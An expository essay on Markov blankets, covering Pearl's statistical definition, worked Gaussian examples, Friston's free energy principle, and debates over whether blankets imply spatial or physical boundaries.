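# Markov blankets as statistical boundaries: why they need no physical border, in neurons and elsewhere

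## What a Markov blanket is

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other groups of variables. Someone who knows the values of the variables in the blanket learns nothing more about one group by looking at the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). For more than twenty years afterward, few people outside computer science had reason to learn it.

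Since about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and a growing number of collaborators have used the idea differently, taking a Markov blanket to mark where a cell, a brain or an organism ends and its surroundings begin. The familiar edges of living things are physical, such as a membrane or skin. A Markov blanket is a pattern in a set of probabilities, and its definition doesn't involve space, so it might mark an edge where there is no physical border. How widely this idea applies depends a good deal on the exact definition.

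### Conditional independence

The readings of two thermometers in the same room rise and fall together, so knowing one helps predict the other. But if the true temperature is already known, and the thermometers' errors are unrelated, knowing one reading doesn't improve the prediction of the other. The readings are dependent, but they are conditionally independent given the temperature.

Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, give the formal version. Two sets of variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third set Z if

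p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z)

for all values x, y and z, leaving aside values of z that have probability zero. Here p(x | z) means the probability of x given z. Dividing both sides by p(y | z) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read, p(x | y, z) = p(x | z): for someone who has z, adding y does not change the probability of x. Pearl and his co-authors wanted this for a practical reason. A program that reasons about hundreds of variables has to find out which of them it can leave out of a given calculation, and conditional independence is what licenses leaving them out.

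### The blanket and the boundary

A Markov blanket of a variable X in a larger collection is any set B of the other variables such that, given B, X is independent of the remaining variables. The definition also applies when X is a group of variables.

This definition is permissive. All the variables other than X form a blanket, since none remain outside for X to depend on, and adding variables to any blanket gives another blanket. A more informative set is the Markov boundary, which *Causal Markov Boundaries* (2021), following Pearl, defines as a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it. Some writers, including Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, reserve the word "blanket" for this minimal set. A variable can have more than one boundary. If a boundary contains one of two variables that are exact copies of each other, replacing it with the other gives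 an equally valid boundary.

### Reading a blanket off a graph

Checking every possible set of variables is infeasible in a large problem, so Pearl drew the dependencies as a directed acyclic graph. Each variable is a node, with an arrow to it from each variable it directly depends on. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The joint probability of all the variables is then the product of each variable's probability given its parents. The graph and these probabilities together form a Bayesian network.

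In such a network, X's parents, its children, and its children's other parents (often called co-parents) together always form a Markov blanket of X. The co-parents usually surprise people, because no arrow connects them to X.

Pearl and colleagues illustrate the rule with a graph of five numbered nodes. Node 1 could stand for the season, which influences both rain (2) and the use of a garden sprinkler (3). Rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the grass is wet (4), and wet grass influences whether the path beside it is slippery (5). Under the rule, rain's blanket consists of the season, the grass and the sprinkler.

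To see why the sprinkler belongs there, suppose that the season is fixed, that it rains on half the days, and that the sprinkler runs on half the days regardless of the rain. The grass is wet if either or both happen. Three of the four equally likely combinations make the grass wet, and two of those three include rain, so someone who sees wet grass should put the probability of rain at 2/3. If she then finds that the sprinkler was off, the probability rises to 1, and if she finds that it was on, the probability drops back to 1/2. The sprinkler has no effect on the weather, but once she knows the grass is wet, the sprinkler is evidence about the weather. Pearl calls this pattern, in which finding one cause of an observed effect makes the other less necessary, "explaining away."

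So the season and the grass alone are not a blanket for rain. The slippery path, on the other hand, can stay out, because it depends on the rain only through the grass, and someone who has looked at the grass learns nothing more about the rain by stepping on the path. (If she has not looked at the grass, the slippery path is itself enough to make rain and sprinkler dependent, since it is indirect evidence that the grass is wet.)

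The rule gives a Markov blanket, but Pearl and his co-authors point out that this blanket is not always minimal, so it may not be a Markov boundary. They also note that a graph of the same probabilities, built by adding the variables in a different order, might show a smaller blanket.

Markov blankets mostly gave statisticians shorter calculations. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a network with 18 unobserved variables in which a standard approximation estimates each variable by averaging over the other 17. One of these variables has a blanket of two parents, two children and two co-parents, so its estimate requires averaging over only those six. The reduction is much larger in networks with thousands of variables.

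### Three Gaussian variables

The simplest interesting network is a chain, in which each variable depends only on the one before it. The blanket of a variable inside the chain is its two neighbours. A variable in the middle also separates the variables before it from those after it. A chain of three variables is small enough to work through completely.

Let the three variables μ (internal), b (blanket) and η (external) have a joint Gaussian distribution with means of zero. Either of two matrices then specifies the distribution. The covariance matrix shows how strongly each pair varies together, with the variances on its diagonal, and the precision matrix is its inverse.

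| | Precision: μ | Precision: b | Precision: η | Covariance: μ | Covariance: b | Covariance: η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ (internal) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b (blanket) | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| η (external) | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The covariance of μ and η is 1/4, so they are dependent. Seeing η alone reduces the variance of μ from 3/4 to 2/3, which is a modest but real improvement in prediction. For Gaussian variables, the covariance that remains between two of them once a third is known equals their original covariance minus the product of their covariances with the third, divided by the third's variance. Here that is

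1/4 − (1/2)(1/2)/1 = 0.

For Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so b is a Markov blanket between μ and η. Knowing b reduces the variance of μ to 1/2, and knowing η as well does not reduce it further.

The zero in the corner of the precision matrix gives the answer without any of this arithmetic. The joint density is proportional to exp(−(μ² + b² + η² − μb − bη)), and no term contains both μ and η. When b is fixed, the density therefore splits into one factor that involves μ and another that involves η, so μ and η are conditionally independent given b. More generally, as Heins and Da Costa (2022) set out in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, two variables at a Gaussian steady state are conditionally independent given all the others if and only if their entry in the precision matrix is zero.

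In the example, μ cannot replace b as the blanket. Conditioning on μ leaves a covariance of 1/2 − (1/2)(1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 between b and η, so μ does not separate them.

The calculation did not assign a location to any variable. The three variables could be voltages inside a single cell, or temperatures in three cities, with b the city furthest from the other two. "Middle" refers to the order of the rows in a table, and reordering the rows does not change any dependency. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) describes Pearl's concept as "a formal property of a graph, with no physical interpretation attached". The paper later identifies a cup's blanket with its wall, rim and handle, but only after letting each variable stand for a place on or around the cup.

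### Internal, external, sensory and active states

For a system that changes over time, the variables are states, and their probabilities usually come from the steady-state density, the distribution over states that no longer changes. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, formalises the boundary between a thing and its environment as a Markov blanket of this density, but adds that a blanket over whole trajectories has since come to seem the better definition. Both definitions divide the model's states into internal states (μ), external states (η) and the blanket states (b) that separate them. Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, write this separation as p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

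The blanket states divide further into sensory and active states, according to the direction of influence. Internal states do not influence sensory states, external states do not influence active states, and internal and external states do not influence each other directly. All other influences are allowed, so sensory and active states may act on each other and on both internal and external states. In an example from Parr and his co-authors, a person looks at an object. The object's location is an external state, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state. The blanket consists of the activity of the retina, which is a sensory state, and the angle of the eye, which is an active state.

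This second division needs more information than the first, because the modeller must know how the system changes over time. The three-variable example has a blanket but no sensory or active states, because a covariance matrix is symmetric and so cannot show whether μ influences b or b influences μ.

"Internal" and "external" also depend on the choice of system. Parr and colleagues note that their analysis is not tied to a particular spatial or temporal scale. Someone studying a population will count most of its members' states as internal. If they then study a single member, they will count the states of all the others as external, even if no member has moved.

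### What the free energy principle claims

Friston's free energy principle proposes that a system with a Markov blanket behaves as if it inferred the causes of its sensory states. For each value of the blanket there is a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, so if different blanket values go with different internal states, an observer can read the internal state as an estimate of the external one. In the Gaussian example, the most likely internal and external states are both b/2, so the estimate equals the internal state. Friston then takes the internal state to represent a whole probability distribution q over external states, and defines the free energy as F = −ln p(b) + D. The first term, called surprise, is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. The second measures how far q is from the correct distribution, p(η | b), and is never negative, so F is never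 smaller than the surprise. Friston claims that at steady state the internal and active states change, on average, in the direction that lowers F. The changes in internal states bring q closer to the correct distribution, which resembles perception, while the changes in active states keep the system near the conditions it usually occupies, as when an animal keeps its temperature within a narrow range.

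The claim needs a blanket to define the thing it is about. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) reverse a common question of biology and ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" To answer it, they have to pick out a thing from a description that contains only states and probabilities. Conditional independence allows a thing to interact with its surroundings and still be distinct from them, whereas two fully independent sets of states would be two unconnected systems. The inference needs the blanket too. Because p(η | b, μ) = p(η | b), the blanket states alone determine the correct distribution over external states, and the internal states add no further information. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) describes the blanket condition as necessary but not sufficient. The Gaussian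 example shows why. If the −1 that links μ and b is replaced with 0, b still separates μ from η, but μ no longer carries information about anything else.

### From statistics to biology

Friston and his co-authors had used Markov blankets in papers from 2007 and 2008, but as Pearl did, to determine which variables a calculation had to include. The new use appears in Friston and Ao's *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011, in a journal volume dated 2012). They asked what it means for an agent's states to be distinct from those of its environment, and answered that a Markov blanket separates the two. Their examples of blanket states were the activity of photoreceptors, which are sensory, and of motor neurons, which are active.

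*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) made the idea widely known. It argues that a Markov blanket is almost inevitable where forces act only at short range, and that any system with a blanket and stable long-run statistics will appear to maintain itself. Friston illustrated this with a simulated "primordial soup" of interacting particles. He tabulated which particles influenced which, labelled the most densely connected group as internal, and found its blanket by taking its parents, children and co-parents, following Pearl's rule.

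Most of the later problems start with that step. Pearl's rule holds for acyclic graphs, but an organism and its environment act on each other in loops. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the early intuitions of the free energy principle to acyclic models. In a system with loops, inferring conditional independence from missing influences requires a separate argument. Bruineberg and his co-authors have a more philosophical worry, that around 2012 and 2013 a tool for describing models began to be treated as a part of the world. They propose calling the tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed part of the world a "Friston blanket".

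## Why a Markov blanket needs no border in space

The definition of a Markov blanket requires only conditional independence, which is a relation between variables. Variables don't need locations, so a set of them can be a blanket even if no physical surface corresponds to it.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that the formalism applies where there is no surface. Whatever the formalism picks out may still not be a real thing.

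### From the definition to the conclusion

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) describes blanket states as an "informational boundary". The paper takes state spaces to be Euclidean, but these spaces have one axis for each variable and are distinct from physical space. If a model of a cell contains one voltage and one calcium concentration, its state space is a plane with those two quantities as its axes. Each point on the plane is a condition the cell can be in, not a place in the cell. A blanket divides the model's variables into groups, rather than dividing a region of physical space in two as a membrane does. The cup's blanket was a surface only because the modeller used variables that stood for places.

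A single example is enough to show that a Markov blanket can exist without a physical surface. Suppose a bank balance changes each day by a random amount that is independent of earlier days. Someone who knows Tuesday's balance can predict Wednesday's just as well without knowing Monday's. Tuesday's balance is therefore a Markov blanket between the other two, even though all three belong to the same account. In a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston makes the general point that in any process of this kind, the present is a blanket between the past and the future.

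*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm that labels each part of a recorded system, at each moment, as object, boundary or environment. Beck and Ramstead tried it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five hanging balls knock against each other. In the most common solution, the swinging balls are the object and the still ones are the environment. A ball counts as boundary only in the brief moment when a collision gives it a high speed, so for most of the recording no ball is the boundary.

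They also gave the algorithm the path of a single point moving on the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaotic motion whose path circles two lobes. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" while it crossed between them, even though with only one point there is nothing for a boundary to enclose.

These results show that a blanket can fit well without looking much like a surface. They don't prove that either system has a blanket, because Beck and Ramstead built one into the model they fitted by fixing every direct link between object and environment at zero.

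In the quantum version of the theory, described in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2021), the blanket between two systems is a screen, which one can picture as an array of bits that each system alternately writes and reads. The paper treats the screen as "an ancillary construct" that belongs to neither system.

Neuroscientists who use Markov blankets have reached the same conclusion. In *Markov blankets in the brain*, Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2021) write that a blanket is "not necessarily a physical boundary such as a cell membrane", and their blanket for a neuron consists of voltages. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) adds that the variables in a blanket need not match the surfaces of neurons one to one.

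### The stronger conclusion

A Markov blanket needs no border in space because its definition doesn't mention location. By the same reasoning, its internal variables don't have to hold together, last, or form something anyone would recognise as an object, since the definition doesn't require these either.

In a chain of ten variables, each of the eight between the ends is a blanket on its own, and there are many larger blankets. Few people would infer that the chain contains eight things. Beck and Ramstead write that, strictly, a blanket indicates one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". Their cradle has a second common solution, in which the still balls are the boundary and the moving ball is environment when it is on the left and object when it is on the right. Both solutions have blankets, and both match ways people naturally see the toy.

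To conclude that a model's Markov blanket marks out a real thing, one needs at least two premises beyond the fact that the model has a blanket. One is that the model's variables correspond to features of the system in a stable and non-arbitrary way. Bruineberg and colleagues insist on this premise, and when they accuse others of confusing the map with the territory, they are largely objecting that it is missing.

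The other premise is a rule for choosing among blankets. In 2013, Friston wrote that there are probably uncountably many Markov blankets in the universe, and asked whether that meant lifelike behaviour was everywhere. He tentatively answered that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning those whose states vary least, but he objected that a petrified stone has low entropy too. Beck and Ramstead prefer the division that gives the simplest good account of the data. This rule is sensible, but it comes from the theory of model selection, and the definition of a blanket doesn't imply it.

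*Design, Cups, and Blankets* separates the two conclusions by distinguishing three levels: Pearl's mathematics, Friston's interpretation of a blanket as a physical boundary, and the algorithm that finds blankets in data. The paper's derivations use only the mathematics and the algorithm. It uses the interpretation to justify treating the resulting blanket as the surface of a cup, so a reader could reject the interpretation without finding an error in any equation.

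The philosopher Andy Clark holds a position between the modest conclusion and the strong one. In a 2017 passage that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, he takes the discovery of a blanket to indicate "some kind of boundary" that is responsible for the independence. This inference is often reasonable, much as a correlation is often reasonable evidence of some causal connection. It leaves open what kind of boundary it is, including whether it is in space.

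### When a blanket is also a boundary in space

Thomas Parr, a neuroscientist at University College London who often writes with Friston, took up that question in *What's special about space?* (2022), a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and his co-authors. He imagines three beads on a string, with a spring between each bead and the next. There is no spring between the outer beads, so no term in the system's energy contains both of their positions. The steady-state density therefore splits into separate factors once the middle bead's position is known, as it did for the three Gaussian variables. This makes the middle bead's position a Markov blanket between the positions of the other two.

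This looks like a boundary in space, but Parr points out that the drawing of three beads in a row already assumes something. Mathematically, the positions are three numbers, which together make a single point in a three-dimensional state space. Putting all three on one line makes sense only because the positions of the beads relative to each other affect how they move. He proposes that a model must have three features before anyone can interpret its blanket as a spatial boundary:

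1. The covariance of the variables must not be spherical. (It is spherical when all the variables have the same variance and none are correlated.) Any non-trivial blanket guarantees this.
2. Given the position of the blanket, the variables on either side must be very unlikely to be right next to it. In the example, the push of the compressed springs ensures this.
3. The model must describe the steady state of a system that changes over time.

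A numerical example, which is not Parr's, helps show which of these features determines the beads' spatial arrangement. The middle bead is at b, and each spring has rest length ℓ. Given b, the positions of the outer beads are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, one with mean b − ℓ and the other with mean b + ℓ. (A weak pull on the middle bead can stop the whole chain from drifting.) The beads are on three parallel strings so that they can pass each other.

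| Spring length ℓ | Covariance of the outer beads, given b | Chance that a given outer bead is past the middle one | Chance that the middle bead is between the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.0000003 | over 0.99999 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the spring length ℓ is 5, an outer bead must be displaced by five standard deviations to get past the middle one, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The middle bead therefore separates the outer two both spatially (almost always) and statistically. When ℓ is 0, each outer bead is equally likely to be on either side of the middle one, and its most probable position is the same as the middle bead's. The beads no longer have a reliable order in space, but the middle one is still a Markov blanket, because spring length changes only the average positions, and conditional independence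 here depends only on the variances and covariances.

With springs of length 0, the system still has a steady state and a non-spherical covariance, so the boundary is spatial because of the repulsion. In this system, the boundary can be more or less spatial, but the conditional independence is exact in every row of the table.

Parr concludes that a spatial boundary requires a special kind of model, not a special kind of blanket. That seems right, although his three features are necessary and probably not sufficient. A string has one dimension, so one bead can keep two others apart. In three dimensions the outer beads could go around it, so a blanket needs many variables, positioned without gaps, to enclose anything.

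### The primordial soup

The simulated soup in *Life as we know it* probably did more than any other example to make people think of blankets as membranes. Friston simulated 128 particles moving in two dimensions. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical states that follow the Lorenz equations. Particles repel each other strongly at close range, and those with similar electrochemical states also attract each other weakly. Friction slows them down, and a pull toward the centre keeps them together. The electrochemical states of each particle respond to the average state of the particles within a distance of one unit. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of the particles, which he called "closed", from influencing any others electrochemically.

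He ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds of simulated time and made a matrix A of which particles had influenced which at least once during the last 256 seconds. From this he calculated

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA.

A records each particle's children. Aᵀ, which is A with its rows and columns exchanged, records each particle's parents, and AᵀA records which particles share a child. B therefore contains everything that Pearl's rule puts into each particle's blanket.

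The calculation still needs a starting set of internal particles. Friston took the principal eigenvector of B, a list of 128 numbers that are largest for the particles in the most densely interconnected cluster, and defined the top eight particles as internal. He then multiplied B by a list with a 1 for each internal particle and a 0 for every other, which picks out the blanket. He labelled a blanket particle "sensory" if external particles influenced it, and "active" if they did not. His later analysis covers 82 external particles, which leaves 38 for the blanket. He chose the number eight, and a different number could have given a different blanket.

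When Friston plotted the result, the internal particles sat close together with the blanket around them, and he compared the active particles to the internal skeleton that supports a cell's membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues think this shape is unsurprising, and the geometry supports them. Influence reaches only one unit, so the parents and children of an internal particle have to come within one unit of it. A co-parent has to come within one unit of a child, so it is at most about two units from the internal particle. (The distances are approximate because the particles move during the 256 seconds.) Friston also reports that no internal particle was ever closed, so every particle that comes within reach of an internal one is its child and has to belong to either the cluster or the blanket. The result has to be a small cluster with a band of blanket particles around it. In his caption, Friston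 describes the links in the matrix as "spatial proximity".

The calculation doesn't use the particles' positions. If every particle could keep its links but move to a random place, the same matrix would give the same blanket, scattered across the soup. The soup therefore supports the argument from the definition, even though the picture shows the blanket as a membrane-like ring. The ring comes from the rule that only neighbours interact.

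Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more damaging objection. They see no clear reason why Friston counted only electrochemical links when the particles also push and pull each other physically. They add that a different threshold for what counts as a link would have produced a very different matrix. Friston partly justifies his choice on the grounds that physical and electrochemical influences both depend on position and so share the same matrix. But this doesn't cover the closed particles, which still push their neighbours despite having no outgoing links in the matrix.

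In practice this may not have changed the picture much, because the closed particles ended up at the edge of the soup, far from the internal cluster. The objection matters more in principle, because whether a particle belongs to the blanket depends on which influences the modeller decides to count, and not on the soup alone.

Friston also inferred the blanket from missing links. He tested statistically for dependence between the two sides and found that the internal particles' electrochemical states predicted the movements of some external particles, including the most distant one. This does not show that the two sides are independent given the blanket. As Heins and Da Costa explain, missing links do not in general guarantee a blanket, so the ring of particles is better called a candidate for one.

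### "Internal" does not mean inside

Hipólito and colleagues apply the labels to a single particle that obeys Newton's laws. Its momentum μ is the internal state, its position a is the active state, and the positions s of all the other particles are the sensory states. With m for the particle's mass and F for the force on it, the equations of motion are

da/dt = μ/m and dμ/dt = F(s, a).

The momenta of the other particles are then external. They can affect this particle's momentum only by first changing the other particles' positions, and they don't directly affect its position, so the equations satisfy the rules for sensory and active states. But a point particle has no inside, so calling its momentum "internal" means only that external states don't directly influence it. Its sensory states are spread over every other particle in the system, however far away.

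Friston labels the same particle differently in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). Position is still the active state, but momentum is the sensory state, because the positions of other particles influence it. Friston counts those positions as outside the particle's blanket, while Hipólito and her co-authors count them as part of it. Momentum is therefore part of the blanket in Friston's labelling but inside the blanket in theirs, even though the physics is the same.

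The example shows how the labels work, but it is a weaker example of a blanket than it looks. At thermal equilibrium, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−H/kT), where H is the total energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For ordinary particles, H is the sum of a potential term that contains only positions and kinetic terms that each contain one particle's momentum. Parr writes the energy of his beads in the same way. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each momentum has its own factor in the probability.

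Momenta are therefore independent of the positions, and of each other, before anyone has observed anything. Positions do form a blanket between one particle's momentum and the rest, but so would the empty set. Nor does the momentum carry any information about the world outside, since its most likely value is zero wherever the other particles are. (This holds for a single moment. Over a stretch of time momentum and position depend on each other, because momentum changes position.)

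### Five kinds of boundary

According to Bruineberg and colleagues, much of the literature treats different kinds of boundary as interchangeable. At least five kinds are worth distinguishing, and the definition of a Markov blanket supplies only the statistical one.

| Kind of boundary | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Statistical | Given the boundary's values, the two sides are independent |
| Causal | Each side influences the other only through the boundary |
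| Spatial | The boundary occupies the places between one region and another |
| Epistemic | A knower on one side can learn about the other only through the boundary |
| Self-producing | The system's own activity makes and renews the boundary |

People most often confuse statistical boundaries with causal ones. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, call a blanket a boundary in a statistical sense, but they explain the independence of the two sides by saying that they "can only influence one another via active and sensory states", which is a claim about causes. The garden sprinkler shows the difference, since it belongs to the blanket of rain without affecting the rain. It is harder to say whether a causal boundary guarantees a statistical one.

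A system can have a Markov blanket without a spatial boundary, and a spatial boundary need not be a Markov blanket. The beads with springs of length 0 have a blanket but no spatial order. Conversely, suppose two people in adjoining rooms are talking on the phone. The wall between them is a spatial boundary, but someone who knew everything about the wall could still predict a good deal about one person's words from the other's, so the state of the wall is not a blanket. Finding a membrane therefore does not prove that the membrane is the blanket. *Multiscale integration* describes a blanket as an "evidential or existential boundary" and then says that the blanket of a cell is its outer membrane, without showing that the membrane is a statistical boundary.

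An epistemic boundary requires a knower. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whom Bruineberg and colleagues discuss, holds that an agent has to infer the hidden causes beyond its blanket from what reaches it at the blanket. This may describe an animal fairly, but it doesn't follow from conditional independence alone. The Newtonian particle's momentum, for example, has a blanket but carries no information about what lies beyond that blanket.

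The self-producing boundary is the most demanding of the five and the one biologists usually have in mind. Friston offers the soup as a simple case of it. He cut the electrochemical influence of the active, sensory and internal particles in turn, and the cluster broke up each time, whereas the intact cluster kept its shape for the same 512 seconds. So the arrangement depends on the activity of its parts. But the simulation has 128 particles throughout, and none of them makes another, whereas a cell makes much of the material of its own membrane.

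The philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022), in another commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and his co-authors, argues that a blanket is the wrong tool for describing this. A network with a blanket describes how a system's structure constrains its activity, but not how the activity produces the structure. She gives the example of pendulum clocks that influence each other through the beam they hang from. When the clocks run down, the beam is still there and will connect them again if someone restarts them. A cell's membrane, however, lasts only as long as the cell keeps rebuilding it.

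## Whether limited influence is enough for a Markov blanket

Friston found the blanket in his primordial soup by looking for missing links, which he treated as conditional independence. Researchers have argued about that step since 2020. The critics were right about the mathematics, as Friston and several of his collaborators have accepted. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much that point matters.

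### The equations of motion

In a model of a system that changes over time, each state has an equation for its rate of change. The rules for internal, external, sensory and active states specify which states may appear in each equation.

| State | Equation of motion | Missing from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| External, η | dη/dt = f₁(η, s, a) + noise | μ |
| Sensory, s | ds/dt = f₂(η, s, a) + noise | μ |
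| Active, a | da/dt = f₃(s, a, μ) + noise | η |
| Internal, μ | dμ/dt = f₄(s, a, μ) + noise | η |

Each f is the predictable part of the change, and the noise in each equation is independent of the noise in the others. One state is coupled to another if it appears in the other's f.

These equations describe what happens in the next instant. Conditional independence is a property of the steady-state density, which describes how often the system is in each combination of states over a long run. During that run, an influence can cross the blanket and leave traces on both sides while the blanket's own states change. So it isn't obvious that missing couplings will produce conditional independence.

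### A one-way chain

In the simplest case, the external state drives the blanket, the blanket drives the internal state, and nothing runs back:

dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = η − b + noise

dμ/dt = b − μ + noise

In matrix form, with x = (η, b, μ), the system is dx = −Ax dt + √2 dW, where dW is the noise and the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). It satisfies the equations of motion, with b as a sensory state and no active states.

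The covariance matrix S of the steady state solves AS + SAᵀ = 2I, where I is the identity matrix. The left side is the rate at which the system's own dynamics shrink the covariance, and the right side is the rate at which noise adds to it. Solving entry by entry gives a variance of 1 for η and 3/2 for b, and covariances of 1/2 between η and b, 7/8 between b and μ, and 1/4 between η and μ. The covariance of η and μ that remains once b is known is therefore

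1/4 − (1/2)(7/8)/(3/2) = −1/24.

Conditioning on b changes the correlation between η and μ from 0.18 to −0.04. This removes most of the correlation, but b is not a Markov blanket because the small remainder isn't zero.

The negative sign shows where the leftover dependence comes from. Suppose that b has the same value on two occasions, but η is higher on the first. A higher η pushes b upward, so on that occasion b is more likely to be on its way up, and was probably lower a little earlier. The internal state responds to b with a delay and still reflects those lower values. More exactly, given b now, the covariance between η now and b as it was t time units ago is −t e^(−t)/6. The internal state gives each past value of b a weight of e^(−t), and adding up the products over all t gives −1/24 again. (Someone who knew the whole history of b would learn nothing more about μ from η, which is one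 reason for defining blankets over histories.)

The size of the failure depends on how strongly the states influence each other. If both influences in the chain have strength g instead of 1, the remaining covariance is −g⁴/(16 + 8g²).

| Strength g | Covariance of η and μ | Covariance given b | Size relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | −0.000006 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | −0.0035 | 6% |
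| 1 | 0.25 | −0.042 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | −0.33 | 33% |

Now suppose that every influence runs both ways with equal strength, so that A is symmetric. Then S = A⁻¹ solves the equation, and the precision matrix is A itself. Every missing coupling is a zero in the precision matrix, so the blanket is exact. The three Gaussian variables with precision entries of 2, −1 and 0 have the steady-state distribution of such a system.

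*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* gives the general reason. In thermodynamic equilibrium, every change happens as often as its reverse, and the argument from Parr's beads applies. If no term in the energy links internal to external states, the blanket is exact. But living organisms are not in thermodynamic equilibrium, so limited influence does not guarantee a blanket in the systems that the free energy principle was mainly meant to describe.

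### The counterexamples

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) pointed out that Friston's papers defined the blanket in two ways. *Life as we know it* used the equations of motion, and later papers used conditional independence in the steady state. Friston's 2019 monograph claimed that the first definition implies the second. The critique used two linear systems with one state of each kind to show that neither implies the other.

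In the first system, every state relaxes at rate 1, and each of the eight influences that the equations of motion allow has strength −2/3. The precision entry for the external and internal states is −12/85, but a blanket requires it to be zero. Knowing the sensory and active states reduces the correlation between external and internal states from 0.44 to 0.15. This is a much worse failure than the one-way chain's. In the family of systems examined, the entry is zero only at a few isolated parameter values, so the failure is not due to an unlucky choice of numbers.

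The second system is the reverse case. Its external and internal states influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, yet their precision entry is exactly zero, so the sensory and active states form a Markov blanket between them.

Biehl and colleagues also found errors in later steps of Friston's argument, including the step from a blanket to Bayesian inference. They added that these problems don't conclusively rule out the general ideas behind the principle.

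### Solenoidal flow and Friston's reply

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that of these observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They granted in a footnote that neither condition generally implies the other, but held that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both. They called much of the criticism understandable because early papers had not made this explicit. In another footnote, they said that Pearl's rule, which Friston had used on the soup, does not apply directly to couplings in a dynamical system.

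In 2013, a blanket was supposed to be almost inevitable when forces have a short range. The reply instead makes a blanket one of the conditions for applying the principle. This is reasonable as a clarification, but it means someone has to show which systems have a blanket.

Friston and his co-authors tried to do this by splitting the predictable part of the motion in two:

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x).

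The gradient ∇ℑ points toward less probable states. Γ is the strength of the noise, and the term −Γ∇ℑ pushes the system back toward more probable states, which counteracts the spreading that noise causes. Q is antisymmetric, meaning that entries on opposite sides of its diagonal are equal in size and opposite in sign, so Q∇ℑ runs at right angles to the gradient, along contours of equal probability. This solenoidal flow leaves the steady-state density unchanged.

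For a linear system, the split gives J = (Q − Γ)H, where J is the matrix of couplings and H is the precision matrix. Without circulation, J = −ΓH, and a missing coupling means a zero in the precision matrix. With circulation, a coupling can combine several precision entries, so either matrix can have a zero where the other doesn't. For example, suppose we add a circulation of strength 1/2 between μ and η to the three Gaussian variables. Then η pushes μ directly at rate 1 and μ pushes η at rate −1, but the density stays the same, so b is still an exact blanket.

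The extra condition in the reply is that no solenoidal flow couples the internal and active states to the external and sensory states. Such circulation is allowed within each pair. Friston and colleagues give the examples of an eardrum vibrating with the air, for external and sensory states, and the brain circuits that pace breathing, for internal and active states.

For linear systems, this condition is enough. Internal states don't influence external or sensory states, so those two entries of J are zero. When Q splits as the condition requires, this pair of entries equals an invertible matrix times the two precision entries that link μ to η and s, so both precision entries must also be zero.

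The condition still excludes many systems. By the same algebra, sensory states can influence internal states only through circulation between internal and active states. This rules out the one-way chain, which has no active states, and any other linear system that senses its surroundings without acting. If there is one state of each kind and the noise is equal, the sensory and active states must also influence each other with exactly the same strength.

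Biehl and his co-authors had examined a stricter version, which also forbids circulation between internal and active states and between external and sensory ones. In that version, sensory states cannot directly influence internal states, and active states cannot directly influence external ones, so they doubted that the labels "sensory" and "active" still made sense. Friston and his co-authors treat it as a special case that may be common where interactions are short-range. They give the example of an imagined bacterium whose surface is sensory and whose inner skeleton is active.

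### How often linear systems have blankets

How many systems satisfy such conditions? Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems in which the states influence each other weakly. They wrote the precision matrix as a series, with terms that contain one coupling, then products of two, and so on. To first order, the equations of motion do give a blanket. To second order, with noise of unit strength, the external–internal entry is

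−¼ [(s→η)(s→μ) + (a→η)(a→μ)],

where (s→η) is the strength of the influence of s on η. The blanket fails, apart from lucky cancellations, when a blanket state acts on both sides at once. With all four couplings at 0.1, the entry is −0.005, which would be hard to detect in most experiments.

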